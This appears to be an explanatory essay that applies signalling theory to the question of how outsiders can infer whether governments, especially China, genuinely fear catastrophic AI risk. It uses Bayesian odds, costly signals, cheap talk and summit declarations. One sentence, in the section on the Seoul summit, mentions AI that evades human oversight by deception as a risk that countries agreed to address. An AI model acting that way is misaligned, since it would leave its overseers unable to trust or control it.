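# Signalling theory and how to judge a state's concern about catastrophic AI risk

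## What does it mean to infer a state's concern from its words and acts?

Signalling theory is a part of game theory that studies communication between parties who may have reasons to mislead each other. Scholars of international relations use it to ask when a state's words and acts reveal to other states what it privately knows or wants. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, because governments have begun to warn of catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes harm on a vast scale through loss of human control or through misuse. Outsiders cannot observe whether a government holds the fear it voices, so they have to infer this from its speeches, laws, budgets and treaties.

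Most of the argument is about China. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has thirteen entries, including President Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for measures against loss of control. MIRI, an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, treats such statements as evidence of a desire to coordinate. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, also cites acts in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*: a national emergency plan that lists AI safety alongside pandemics, compulsory safety assessments before generative AI goes on sale, and the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant products from the market.

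Other observers are unconvinced. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argues that America's retreat from AI regulation does not make the Chinese leadership's rhetoric "more sincere". According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese regulators still focus mainly on information security and politically sensitive content, and much less on the loss of human control over AI. Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest asked in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* whether China's new AI safety body showed "a serious national commitment" or was mostly talk. They concluded that the truest test would be action to reduce the risks.

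Some in China also suspect American motives. When the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, staff reporters at the Chinese state newspaper Global Times concluded that the executives were using safety as a pretext for keeping their market dominance (*GT Economic Investigates*, 2026).

### Private information and the reasons to misrepresent it

A government's private information is what it knows about its own fears and aims that others do not. Game theorists sum up this information in a single variable, the player's type. For AI, the types that matter most are "concerned" and "unconcerned", though real governments fall somewhere along a scale. Joel Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) defines the basic game as one between two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows its own type and chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the type,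 and chooses how to act. If China is the sender and the United States the receiver, the signal might be a speech or a new law, and the American response might be to open talks or loosen controls on chip exports.

Signalling theory grew partly out of economics, where Michael Spence in 1973 modelled education as a signal to employers. It also grew out of the study of diplomacy, through Thomas Schelling's work on the credibility of threats in the 1960s and Robert Jervis's book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970).

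*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains that states often cannot overcome the problem of private information by telling each other what they know, because they also have an incentive to misrepresent it. They may exaggerate their willingness to fight in order to win concessions, or hide it to avoid looking like the aggressor. The paper's main example is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his country would not stand for military action against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor was concealing how strongly he backed Austria, because the truth might have turned British opinion and Germany's Social Democrats against him. Each government knew that the other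 had reasons to mislead, so even an honest message was not very convincing.

With AI, a government can gain from seeming more worried than it is. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Beijing complained about American controls on chip exports, while the American side raised the danger that China would misuse AI. Washington justifies the controls partly by citing that danger, as The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) points out, so China can weaken the case for them by appearing careful. A state may also gain ground by persuading a rival to slow down and then not slowing down itself. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Chinese experts suspect the United States of roughly this, seeing American calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China. Seeming worried can also bring prestige. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation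 Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional seat, at a time when senior American officials are unenthusiastic about global rules for AI.

A government can gain by seeming unworried. If it admits to being frightened, it shows its rival how badly it wants an agreement, and the rival can demand more in return. A government that is behind also has reason to play the danger down, because a joint pause would keep it behind. Channing Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed the American proposals as "fearmongering". President Trump wrote before meeting Xi in September 2026 that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Public calm is therefore no better a guide to a government's private view than public alarm.

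Receivers also have a stake in how they interpret signals. American AI companies have told policymakers that China shows little interest in regulating AI or discussing its risks, and The Wire China describes how they use this claim to lobby against stricter oversight at home. These companies would lose an argument against regulation if they concluded that China's concern was real.

### What counts as real concern

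A state has no feelings, and the people within it disagree. Some of China's best-known AI scientists have warned of catastrophe for years. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the creation of the country's AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a significant victory for this group. Few observers doubt that these scientists are sincere, but observers disagree about whether, and how far, the state's decision-makers share their view.

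Observers can test a definition of concern only if it refers to choices. A state has real concern about catastrophic AI risk if its decision-makers are willing to give up something they value to lower that risk. Suppose the leaders would value the loss from a catastrophe at *L*, and a measure would cut its probability by *d*. They should then be willing to give up anything they value at up to *d* × *L* for that measure. If *L* is 1,000 and the measure cuts the probability by two percentage points, they should be willing to give up as much as 20.

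Concern on this definition is a matter of degree, measured by the size of the sacrifice a state's leaders would accept. Leaders who would delay a new model by a month but not by a year have some concern. A government that spends a little on safety research has shown only that it would accept a small sacrifice.

The sacrifice must also be made to reduce catastrophic risk. Removing 3,500 products from the market costs Chinese companies money, but if regulators did it to keep out forbidden political content, it isn't evidence that they fear losing control of AI. The purpose is hard to tell from the wording because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Lee points to a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, which lists six categories of AI risk. Chen began with political security and the use of fake audio and video to stir up unrest, and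 his remedies included stronger Party leadership but no slowdown.

The quantity *d* causes the most trouble, because leaders may be badly frightened and still give up nothing if they believe that their own restraint would not help. If a rival would carry on regardless, so that the same measure cuts the probability by only 0.2 points, the most they should give up falls from 20 to 2, though they fear the catastrophe just as much. A fair test is therefore what a state would give up if its sacrifice did lower the risk, for instance because the rival made the same sacrifice.

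Chinese and American observers already apply a rougher version of the test to each other. In talks between experts from the two countries, some Chinese participants argue that if the United States were truly worried, it would first strengthen its rules at home and would not go on racing at full speed, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in such meetings. On the American side, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, similarly argues that China's appeals for cooperation would be more credible if its companies adopted the best international safety practices at home. This rougher version overlooks *d*, so it counts every failure to hold back as a lack of concern.

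### Concern is not the same as friendly intent

People debating China often confuse whether a state fears the risk with whether its aims are compatible enough with its rival's for the rival to bargain with it safely. A state may fear AI and still want to use it to dominate others, or it may be friendly and think the danger is imaginary.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Derek Thompson (2026) says he often hears Americans argue that the United States must slow down before it builds something it cannot control, but that it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not. People who reason this way keep racing even though they are worried. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that this is a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. But Sheehan doubts that the winner would gain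 a decisive advantage.

Jervis had described a similar trap, the security dilemma, in 1978. As Jack Snyder summarises it in *Robert Jervis*, a survey of Jervis's work, what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, so states that want only to keep what they have may end up in an arms race and even a war. A commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes something like this in AI. Both governments increasingly recognise AI safety as a strategic issue, while their mistrust of each other has grown.

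The two questions give four kinds of state, and each has its typical behaviour.

| | Aims compatible with the rival's | Aims opposed to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| **Concerned about the risk** | Wants limits on both sides and would keep them, but may race if it distrusts the rival | Pays for safety at home, and seeks limits that bind the rival more tightly than itself |
| **Unconcerned about the risk** | Signs agreements for the sake of good relations, and gives up little for safety | Races, and talks of safety when the talk brings an advantage |

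Racing fits three of the four cells easily, and a determined rival could push even a state in the lower-left cell to race. Signing an agreement that requires little is hardly more informative. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down. A government in any of the four cells could have accepted those terms. Spending on safety tests at home is mainly evidence about concern, while a concession that would leave the state exposed if its rival cheated is mainly evidence about intent.

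### How far a piece of evidence should move an observer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much an observer should conclude from a given act. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of concern after the act = odds of concern before the act × likelihood ratio

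The likelihood ratio is the probability that a concerned state would perform the act, divided by the probability that an unconcerned state would. Suppose an observer starts 30% confident that a state is concerned. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The state then does something that 60% of concerned states would do, but only 20% of unconcerned ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives new odds of about 1.29. The observer's confidence therefore rises from 30% to 1.29 / 2.29, or about 56%.

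How strongly a statement or act indicates concern depends only on the ratio between the probability that a concerned government would produce it and the probability that an unconcerned one would. Nearly every concerned government would give speeches about the danger, but if nearly every unconcerned government would too, the ratio is close to 1 and the speeches should barely change anyone's mind. Much of the disagreement over Chinese statements is about how likely an unconcerned government would be to make them. Someone who thinks Beijing has much to gain from sounding worried will expect the same warnings from an unconcerned leadership.

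The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who begins at 10% and accepts the same ratio of 3 ends at only 25%, and would need evidence with a ratio of nearly 12 to reach 56%. Two careful people can therefore agree on how much weight each piece of evidence deserves and still disagree about how concerned China is.

The ratios of several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if each piece adds something to those before it. Thirteen statements that all follow from one decision about what officials should say are little more evidence than one statement. Inaction is also evidence. In the example, 40% of concerned states and 80% of unconcerned ones would not have performed the act, so an observer who sees that a state has not performed it should lower the probability that the state is concerned from 30% to about 18%.

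Nobody has a sample of states known to be concerned or unconcerned from which to calculate such figures, so analysts have to use their own judgement. Estimating the figures is useful because the analyst has to specify how an unconcerned state would have behaved.

### Signals and indices

Jervis's 1970 book distinguishes signals, which a state can send whatever its intentions, from indices, which observers treat as better evidence because they believe them hard to fake. Snyder describes an index as something too costly, or too closely tied to the actor's fundamental nature, to fake. He adds that scholars now usually speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals". These terms don't match Jervis's exactly, because a state may give off an index without meaning to communicate anything. A statement that AI must stay under human control is a signal in Jervis's sense, while the amount of money and staff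 a government assigns to keeping it there is an index.

CnAISDA's founding document calls for thresholds that would give early warning when an AI system might bring "catastrophic or existential risks". Any government could publish those words. In AI Frontiers, Elmgren and his co-authors found that in late 2025 the organisation had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The missing website is telling because a body meant to change how Chinese companies behave would presumably want them to be able to read about it.

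But an index depends on what observers believe, and a state that learns what they are watching can start to manage it. A Chinese-language website is easy to create, and once outsiders treat its absence as a sign of indifference, its appearance proves very little. Staff and budgets are harder to fake, and a record of kept promises is harder still because it takes years to build. According to the same source, none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 had fulfilled them by late 2025. Compliance among companies elsewhere was also patchy, so this is weaker evidence about China in particular than it first appears.

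## When does an act tell a worried state from an unworried one?

The likelihood ratio of an act depends on how often an unconcerned state would perform it, which in turn depends on what that state would give up by acting and what it would gain if others believed it was concerned. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) worked out this connection for an employer who learns how productive workers are only some time after hiring them. Until then, the employer has to go by what they can show, such as their education.

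### Spence's job applicants

In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones only half as much, and it makes nobody better at the job. The employer expects anyone with at least *y\** units to be worth 2 and everyone else to be worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Applicants therefore choose between exactly *y\** units and none, because any other amount costs more without raising the wage. They behave as the employer expects if two conditions hold:

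less productive applicants stay out: 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be above 1

more productive applicants qualify: 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be below 2

If the employer asks for 1.5 units of education, a less productive applicant who qualified would keep only 0.5 after paying for it, and does better by taking the wage of 1 without it. A more productive applicant would keep 1.25, and so does better by qualifying. The employer can then tell the two groups apart perfectly, although the education taught them nothing useful.

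When an act tells a worried state from an unworried one, the outcome is a separating equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024) gives the conditions for an equilibrium in *Lecture 3* of an MIT game theory course. Each type sends the signal that serves it best, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver responds as well as it can given its beliefs, which follow Bayes' rule for every signal that some type actually sends. A pooling equilibrium also meets these conditions, but every type sends the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing.

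The same applicants with the same costs can also pool, meaning they all make the same choice. If the employer assumes that people without the qualification are average, and demands a lot of education before paying more, nobody gets it. If the employer instead assumes that people without it are the worst applicants and people with it are average, everyone may get it to avoid the lowest wage. Spence notes that a job requirement can persist this way even though it conveys no information.

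A difference in signalling costs is therefore necessary for separation but does not guarantee it. In Spence's example, education comes only in lumps of one unit or three. Everyone finds one unit worth acquiring and even productive workers don't find three worthwhile, so education fails to distinguish them. Governments may face a similar choice on AI. Almost any government would publish a risk report, but even a frightened one might refuse to halt its most advanced projects alone.

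*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces how the idea passed from Spence into international relations, where scholars used it to explain how a state willing to fight can distinguish itself from one that is bluffing. Andrew Kydd later used a separating equilibrium to explain how rivals reassure each other. But Spence limited his theory to markets with many signallers, each of whom appears too rarely to build a reputation, and his employer corrects mistaken beliefs by hiring one group of workers after another. States are few and deal with each other constantly, and observers can't check a large sample of them afterwards to see which were really worried, so a mistaken belief about what a safety law reveals can last much longer than one about what a degree reveals.

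### The same test for a safety measure

Suppose a law makes companies submit every advanced AI model to outside testing before release, and costs a country 14 in money and delay. A concerned government values the added safety at 8, so its net cost is 6. (If it values the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000, as in the earlier example, a benefit of 8 means the law cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points.) An unconcerned government places no value on the added safety, so its net cost is the full 14. Being believed to be concerned is worth 10 to either government, perhaps because a rival would then ease its export controls. For now, assume that the rival rewards every state that passes the law and no others.

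The concerned government gains 4 by passing the law and the unconcerned one would lose 4, so only the concerned government passes it. An observer who sees the law can therefore be certain that the government is concerned. This result fails under small changes to the figures, as the table shows for an observer who starts 30% confident.

| | Worth of being believed | Net cost if concerned | Net cost if unconcerned | Who acts | Confidence after seeing the act |
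|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original law** | 10 | 6 | 14 | Concerned only | 100% |
| **Larger reward** | 16 | 6 | 14 | Both | 30% |
| **Cheap measure** | 10 | 2 | 2 | Both | 30% |
| **Equally expensive measure** | 10 | 9 | 9 | Both | 30% |
| **Stricter law** | 10 | 12 | 20 | Neither | No act to see |

The equally expensive measure costs a concerned state half as much again as the original law does, and it reveals nothing. Expense alone is not evidence. An act separates the types only if it costs the unconcerned state more than being believed is worth to it, and costs the concerned state less:

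cost to a concerned state < worth of being believed < cost to an unconcerned state

Biologists reached a similar conclusion about animals. Many of them once held that a signal could be honest only if it handicapped the animal sending it, a view called the handicap principle. Later models showed that a signal can stay honest without handicapping honest senders, as long as a cheat would lose by sending it, as Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) explain in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* applies this to the peacock's train, the textbook handicap, which turns out not to hinder movement. Males with longer trains even take off faster. A government that valued the added safety at the full 14 would likewise lose nothing on balance by passing the testing law, and passing it would still show that the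 government was concerned, because an unconcerned one would lose by copying it.

A measure costs an unconcerned state less if it also serves another purpose. Suppose the testing law also helped such a government control political content, and the government valued that at 7. The law's net cost to the government would then be 7, and it would pass the law for a reward of 10. An analyst therefore cannot judge a state's concern from a measure's cost in money and delay alone.

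Being believed may also be worth more to one type than to the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies an extreme case, in which the United States is about to acquire overwhelmingly powerful AI and wants to convince rivals that it would not use it to destroy them. The two types in the paper differ in intent, one being restrained and the other aggressive. Both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive type gains more by avoiding it, because it goes on to dominate everyone else. It will therefore match any sum that a restrained government spends up front to prove its restraint.

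Concern about AI can raise the same difficulty. An unconcerned state that persuades its rival to slow down can race ahead, so being believed might be worth 15 to it and only 10 to a concerned state. It would then accept the cost of 14, and the types would pool despite the gap of 8 between their costs. Patell and Guest also point out that a state's type can change with its leaders. Even an act that separates the types perfectly may be evidence only about the government that performed it.

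### Partial pooling

In the second row of the table, the rival keeps giving a reward of 16 although it has learned nothing. A rival that considers 30% too low to justify the reward would stop. But if it stopped altogether, unconcerned states would no longer gain by imitating. Only concerned states would then pass the law, and the rival would want to reward them again. The result can be an equilibrium in which some unconcerned states imitate and others do not.

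Suppose that 30 of 100 states are concerned. All 30 pass a law, and so do 35 of the 70 unconcerned states. An observer who sees a state pass the law should put the probability that it is concerned at 30/65, or about 46%. The likelihood ratio is 2, so passing the law is evidence of concern, but not very strong evidence. A state that doesn't pass it must be unconcerned, because every concerned state does.

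Exactly half of unconcerned states imitate if the rival requires at least that 46% before easing its controls, and then eases them seven times out of eight. An imitator gains 16 × 7/8 = 14 on average and loses 14 by imitating, so unconcerned states are indifferent to whether they imitate. The fractions represent what each side cannot predict about the other, and don't mean that governments legislate at random.

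A rival learns much more from the same law if it eases its controls in proportion to its confidence instead of all at once. At 46% confidence, the reward would be worth less than half of the full 16, and imitation would lose money. Unconcerned states would imitate only until confidence fell to 87.5%, where the reward is 14, and about 6% of them would do so.

Signals tell an observer less when they are easier to imitate. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who submit work to prove their ability and may use AI to produce it. AI saves able people less effort than it saves the less able, so the gap in effort narrows and both groups can end up submitting work of the same standard. Where this full pooling breaks down, partial pooling, in which only some of the less able imitate the able, can survive, because the observer thinks better of everyone who submits the work when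 there are fewer imitators. Governments that use risk assessments and national plans to prove their concern face the same problem, since AI can now draft both.

Pooling on a costly act is also fragile if checking takes effort. Wolitzky describes a 2021 model by the economist Tommaso Denti in which the receiver must make an effort to observe the signal. A receiver who is sure that everyone complies has no reason to make that effort, and once nobody looks, the weaker type stops complying. If every country were expected to test its models and inspection were expensive, some unconcerned countries would quietly give up testing, though fewer would do so as inspection became cheaper.

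### An act that nobody expected

Bayes' rule doesn't determine what observers should believe when a state does something that neither a worried nor an unworried state was expected to do, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The theory therefore allows any belief, including a mistaken one. If observers would treat a unilateral halt to AI training as a trick, even a worried government has no reason to halt, and because no government halts, observers never find out that they were wrong.

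In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, a way to rule out such beliefs. *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), a teaching handout, says an equilibrium fails if two conditions hold. One type would gain from the unexpected act if others recognised it as that type, and no other type could gain from the act whatever anyone believed. Wolitzky explains the reasoning through an imaginary speech in which the sender asks the receiver to rule out every type that could not have gained by acting and making the speech.

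The criterion can be applied to a government that passes the testing law when no other country has one, nobody expects one, and no country is getting a reward. Under the original figures, an unconcerned government would lose 4 by passing it even if everyone believed it was concerned, while a concerned one would gain 4 if believed. The observer should therefore conclude that the government is concerned. If being believed is worth 16, both types could gain, so the criterion doesn't show which type the government is.

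Under a stricter rule called D1, developed by Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel, observers attribute an unexpected act to the type of government that would gain from it under the wider range of responses. With a reward of 16, a concerned government gains on average if its chance of getting the reward is above 37.5%, while an unconcerned one needs a chance above 87.5%. Observers using D1 would therefore attribute an unexpected testing law to a concerned government. But if observers reliably reasoned this way, unconcerned governments would notice and start passing testing laws too, so the inference is safest for the first such law.

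Both rules have weaknesses. Wolitzky shows that the intuitive criterion picks out the separating equilibrium with the least signalling in Spence's model when there are two types, but the argument fails with three or more. A mildly concerned government that does something surprising can be sure only that observers will think it at least mildly concerned, which may not be enough to justify the act. An unconcerned government might be tempted to do the same thing because observers could take it for a very worried one. Real governments differ in their degree of concern, so the criterion supports only the conclusion that the most indifferent are unlikely to have acted. Another objection, which Wolitzky calls the Stiglitz critique, is that if senders can make speeches explaining their acts, the model should include those speeches and what observers infer from them.

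### What silence reveals

Silence suggests that a state is unconcerned only to the extent that a concerned state would have been likely to speak. In the earlier example, where 60% of concerned states would have acted, seeing no act cut an observer's confidence that the state was concerned from 30% to 18%. If only 20% of concerned governments and 15% of unconcerned ones would issue a warning, an observer who starts at 30% and hears no warning should still be about 29% confident.

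Concerned parties can have good reasons to keep quiet. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability. A warning lets others defend themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software, but it also hints to competitors that the laboratory is ahead, and they may speed up their own research. More advanced laboratories lose more when this happens, so the most advanced ones withhold their findings most often. This holds even if the laboratory's only motive for reporting is to prevent an accident. A silent laboratory may therefore have found nothing, or it may have found something alarming. A government whose scientists had made such a discovery would face the same choice about whether to warn others.

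Ding finds that if the benefit of warning is small, every laboratory may stay silent, because each expects its competitor to take a warning as a sign of a technical lead. The intuitive criterion cannot rule out this outcome, since both advanced and less advanced laboratories would gain from warning if the competitor did not react. The D1 criterion can rule it out, because less advanced laboratories would gain from warning under a wider range of competitor reactions than advanced ones would.

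Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but in a wide range of cases it also makes each warning more likely to cause the competitor to accelerate, even though the competitor's estimate of the sender's progress does not change. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate would not notice that the race had sped up.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England, produced a declaration that almost any government could sign. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it on 1 November 2023, including the United States, China, Britain, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government (2023) presented it as a "world-first agreement" on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*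 (UK government, 2023) states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The duties are much weaker than the warning. The signatories "resolve" to work together, to support an international network of safety research, and to identify, understand and "as appropriate" act on the risks. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The text sets no deadline, budget, inspections or penalties. Countries may take different approaches, and governments should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

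An unconcerned state seems to have had little reason to refuse to sign. Kenya and Rwanda had no frontier AI industry to restrain, and the United States and China could sign without changing any plan for theirs. A government might have worried about setting a precedent for binding rules, but the clauses on national circumstances largely met that worry. Only a government that wanted to deny the danger publicly, or to reject international cooperation on AI on principle, had a real motive to stay away. The others could gain a place in the talks by giving up almost nothing, much as with the easy measure in the table.

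If 98% of concerned governments and 93% of unconcerned ones would have signed, an observer who was 30% confident that a government was concerned should have been only 31% confident after it signed. A refusal would have lowered the observer's confidence much more, from 30% to about 11%, which gave unconcerned governments another reason to sign.

MIRI nevertheless lists the Declaration among its promising signals from China. It quotes passages on trustworthy AI and the need for international cooperation, but leaves out the sentence on catastrophic harm, which bears more directly on concern. China's signature shows that Beijing would accept that sentence in a joint text with Washington, which is some evidence against outright denial. But it shows no more about China than about the other 27 countries that signed. The United States is still a signatory, although its senior officials have since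 become less enthusiastic about global rules for AI, and the Declaration imposes no penalty for that change.

More demanding texts from the same series of summits had fewer signatories, partly because of who was invited. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the second day at Bletchley, names ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies, but not China. Ten countries and the European Union also signed the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, notes that Seoul used the same guest list as Bletchley and that China was invited only to the ministers' meeting, so its absence from the leaders' declaration is not evidence of how concerned it was.

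The ministers' statement at Seoul is a better test, because China could have signed it. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed it. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping to build biological and chemical weapons. The Independent reported that the risks also included AI that evades human oversight by deception, and that China took part in the talks but did not sign.

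An unconcerned government would have had more reason to refuse this text than the Bletchley one, so the refusal is some evidence against Chinese concern. The evidence is weaker if concerned governments would often have refused too. A concerned government in Beijing might have objected to a group led by Britain, South Korea and the United States deciding which AI models were too dangerous. The governments that signed gave up little, since they agreed only to develop thresholds.

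### Why larger rewards make safe conduct less informative

Raising the reward from 10 to 16 turned a perfectly revealing law into an uninformative one. A rival that encourages safety by offering more to states that behave safely therefore makes it harder to find out which of them care. The larger reward may still be right because it increases safety: both states test their models in the second row of the table, whereas only one does in the first.

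Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Muddled Information* that the effect is general when senders differ in two ways. Each has a natural action, which is what it would do if nobody were judging it, and a gaming ability, which is how easily it can do more than that for show. A government's natural action might be the amount of safety work it would do unobserved, and its gaming ability might depend on how easily it can order companies to publish impressive documents.

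The main example in Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, a set of slides, makes the trade-off explicit. A sender with natural action *η* and gaming ability *γ* chooses an action *x*. Its payoff is the stakes *s* multiplied by the observer's estimate of *η*, minus a cost of (*x* − *η*)²/*γ*. If each extra unit of action raises the observer's estimate by *b*, the sender does best by choosing:

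*x* = *η* + *sbγ*/2

Observers see only the total amount of safety work. Suppose one government would naturally do 10 units and has a gaming ability of 2, while another would do 4 and has a gaming ability of 10. When *sb* is 1, they do 11 and 9 units, so the more concerned government looks more concerned. When *sb* is 4, they do 14 and 24, so the less concerned government does. Observers who understand this will read less into each unit of work, which lowers *b*. Frankel and Kartik find that higher stakes nevertheless leave observers knowing less about natural actions and more about gaming ability.

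Adding observers can also make an action less informative to those already watching, as Frankel and Kartik show. If a testing law impresses investors and neutral governments as well as the rival, it brings a larger total reward, so more unconcerned states will find it worth passing. The same law is better evidence of concern if the government passed it before anyone had offered something in return.

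## What can statements that cost nothing reveal?

Governments have talked about catastrophic AI risk far more than they have legislated on it, so most of the evidence about their concern is what they say. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as messages that cost nothing, bind nobody and can't be verified, but may still change what the listener believes. By the reasoning applied to the testing law, the cost of such messages reveals nothing about a government's concern, because they cost an unconcerned government no more than a concerned one. The messages can still be informative because speakers also care how the listener responds, and a response can suit one type of government better than the other.

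### When words alone are enough

In Farrell and Rabin's main example, a company must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If she is able, she values the demanding job at 2 and the undemanding one at 0. If she is less able, she values the demanding job at 0 and the undemanding one at 1. Sally tells the truth, because a lie would put her in the wrong job. If the demanding job were better paid, so that a less able Sally also valued it at 2, she would claim to be able whether or not she was, and the company would learn nothing from her claim.

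A receiver can make cheap talk more honest by answering it with something that only an honest sender would want. A rival that hears a government profess concern about AI is in the same position as the company. If the rival responds by easing export controls, every government wants to be believed. If the rival instead proposes joint safety tests that would occupy some of each country's best engineers, a concerned government gains, while an unconcerned one loses engineers to work it considers pointless, so only the concerned government has a reason to profess concern.

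Honest statements may still be ignored. If the company ignores whatever Sally says, she has no reason to say one thing rather than another, and if what she says doesn't depend on the truth, the company is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" An American who dismisses every Chinese statement as propaganda has a self-consistent position, but would miss an honest warning.

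### How exaggeration reduces a scale to a few categories

A government may want to seem only somewhat more concerned than it is. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled what a sender can convey in that situation, and most later work on cheap talk builds on their model. In the standard version, the sender's concern *t* is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver estimates *t* and acts on the estimate. The sender wants the estimate to be *t* + *b*, where *b* is its bias, and its loss grows with the square of the difference between the estimate and *t* + *b*. Both sides know *b*.

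Exact statements cannot stay credible in this setting. If *b* is 0.05, a government at 0.40 would claim to be at 0.45. A receiver who knows this would subtract 0.05, so the government would claim 0.50, and so on. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the sender reveals, in effect, only which of several ranges its type falls in. Ranges work because they rule out small exaggerations. A government that would like to add 0.05 will not send the next message up if that would add 0.3.

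A government exactly on the boundary between two ranges must find both messages equally good. The receiver's estimate after each message is the midpoint of that range, so the government's ideal, the boundary plus *b*, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes every range wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* ranges the extra widths add up to 4*b* × (1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)), or 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and they have to fit on a scale of length 1:

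2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

When *b* is 1/20, three ranges give 0.6, which meets the condition, and four give 1.2, which does not. The three ranges have widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the breaks between them fall near 0.13 and 0.47. A government at the upper break would like an estimate of about 0.52, which is equally far from the midpoints of the ranges on either side, 0.30 and 0.73.

| Bias *b* | Most ranges possible | Breaks between ranges | Estimate after the strongest message |
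|---|---|---|---|
| **1/20** | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.73 |
| **1/10** | 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| **1/5** | 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| **1/4 or more** | 1 | None | 0.50 |

When the bias is 1/4 or more, a government's statements convey no information, and the observer's estimate stays at its starting value of 0.50. When the bias is 1/5, they convey some. Nine-tenths of governments send the stronger message, which raises the estimate only to 0.55, while the weaker message lowers it to 0.05. When observers know that a government likes to overstate its concern, they learn more from an admission of indifference than from a warning.

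The pattern reverses for a government that wants to seem calmer than it is, perhaps to protect its bargaining position, because its admissions of fear are then the revealing messages. Beijing plausibly has motives both to overstate its concern and to understate it. In September 2026 its foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, and that same month, in Washington, Xi called for human control of AI. Observers who disagree about how much such statements reveal often disagree about the size of the model's *b*, and even about its sign.

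The model also assumes that the sender knows its own type. Matt Sheehan suggested in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 that Beijing had raised AI safety for discussion without yet making up its mind. If so, even an honest statement could reveal only that the leadership was undecided.

### Promises about what a state will do

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement of intent. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. It is self-committing if a speaker who expects the listener to believe it wants to carry it out.

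A promise to hold back on AI fails both tests if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In Farrell and Rabin's version, the players get 7 each if both cooperate and 6 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 5 and the other gets 8. A state would like its rival to hold back whether or not it plans to do so itself, and racing gives it a higher payoff even if the rival believes the promise.

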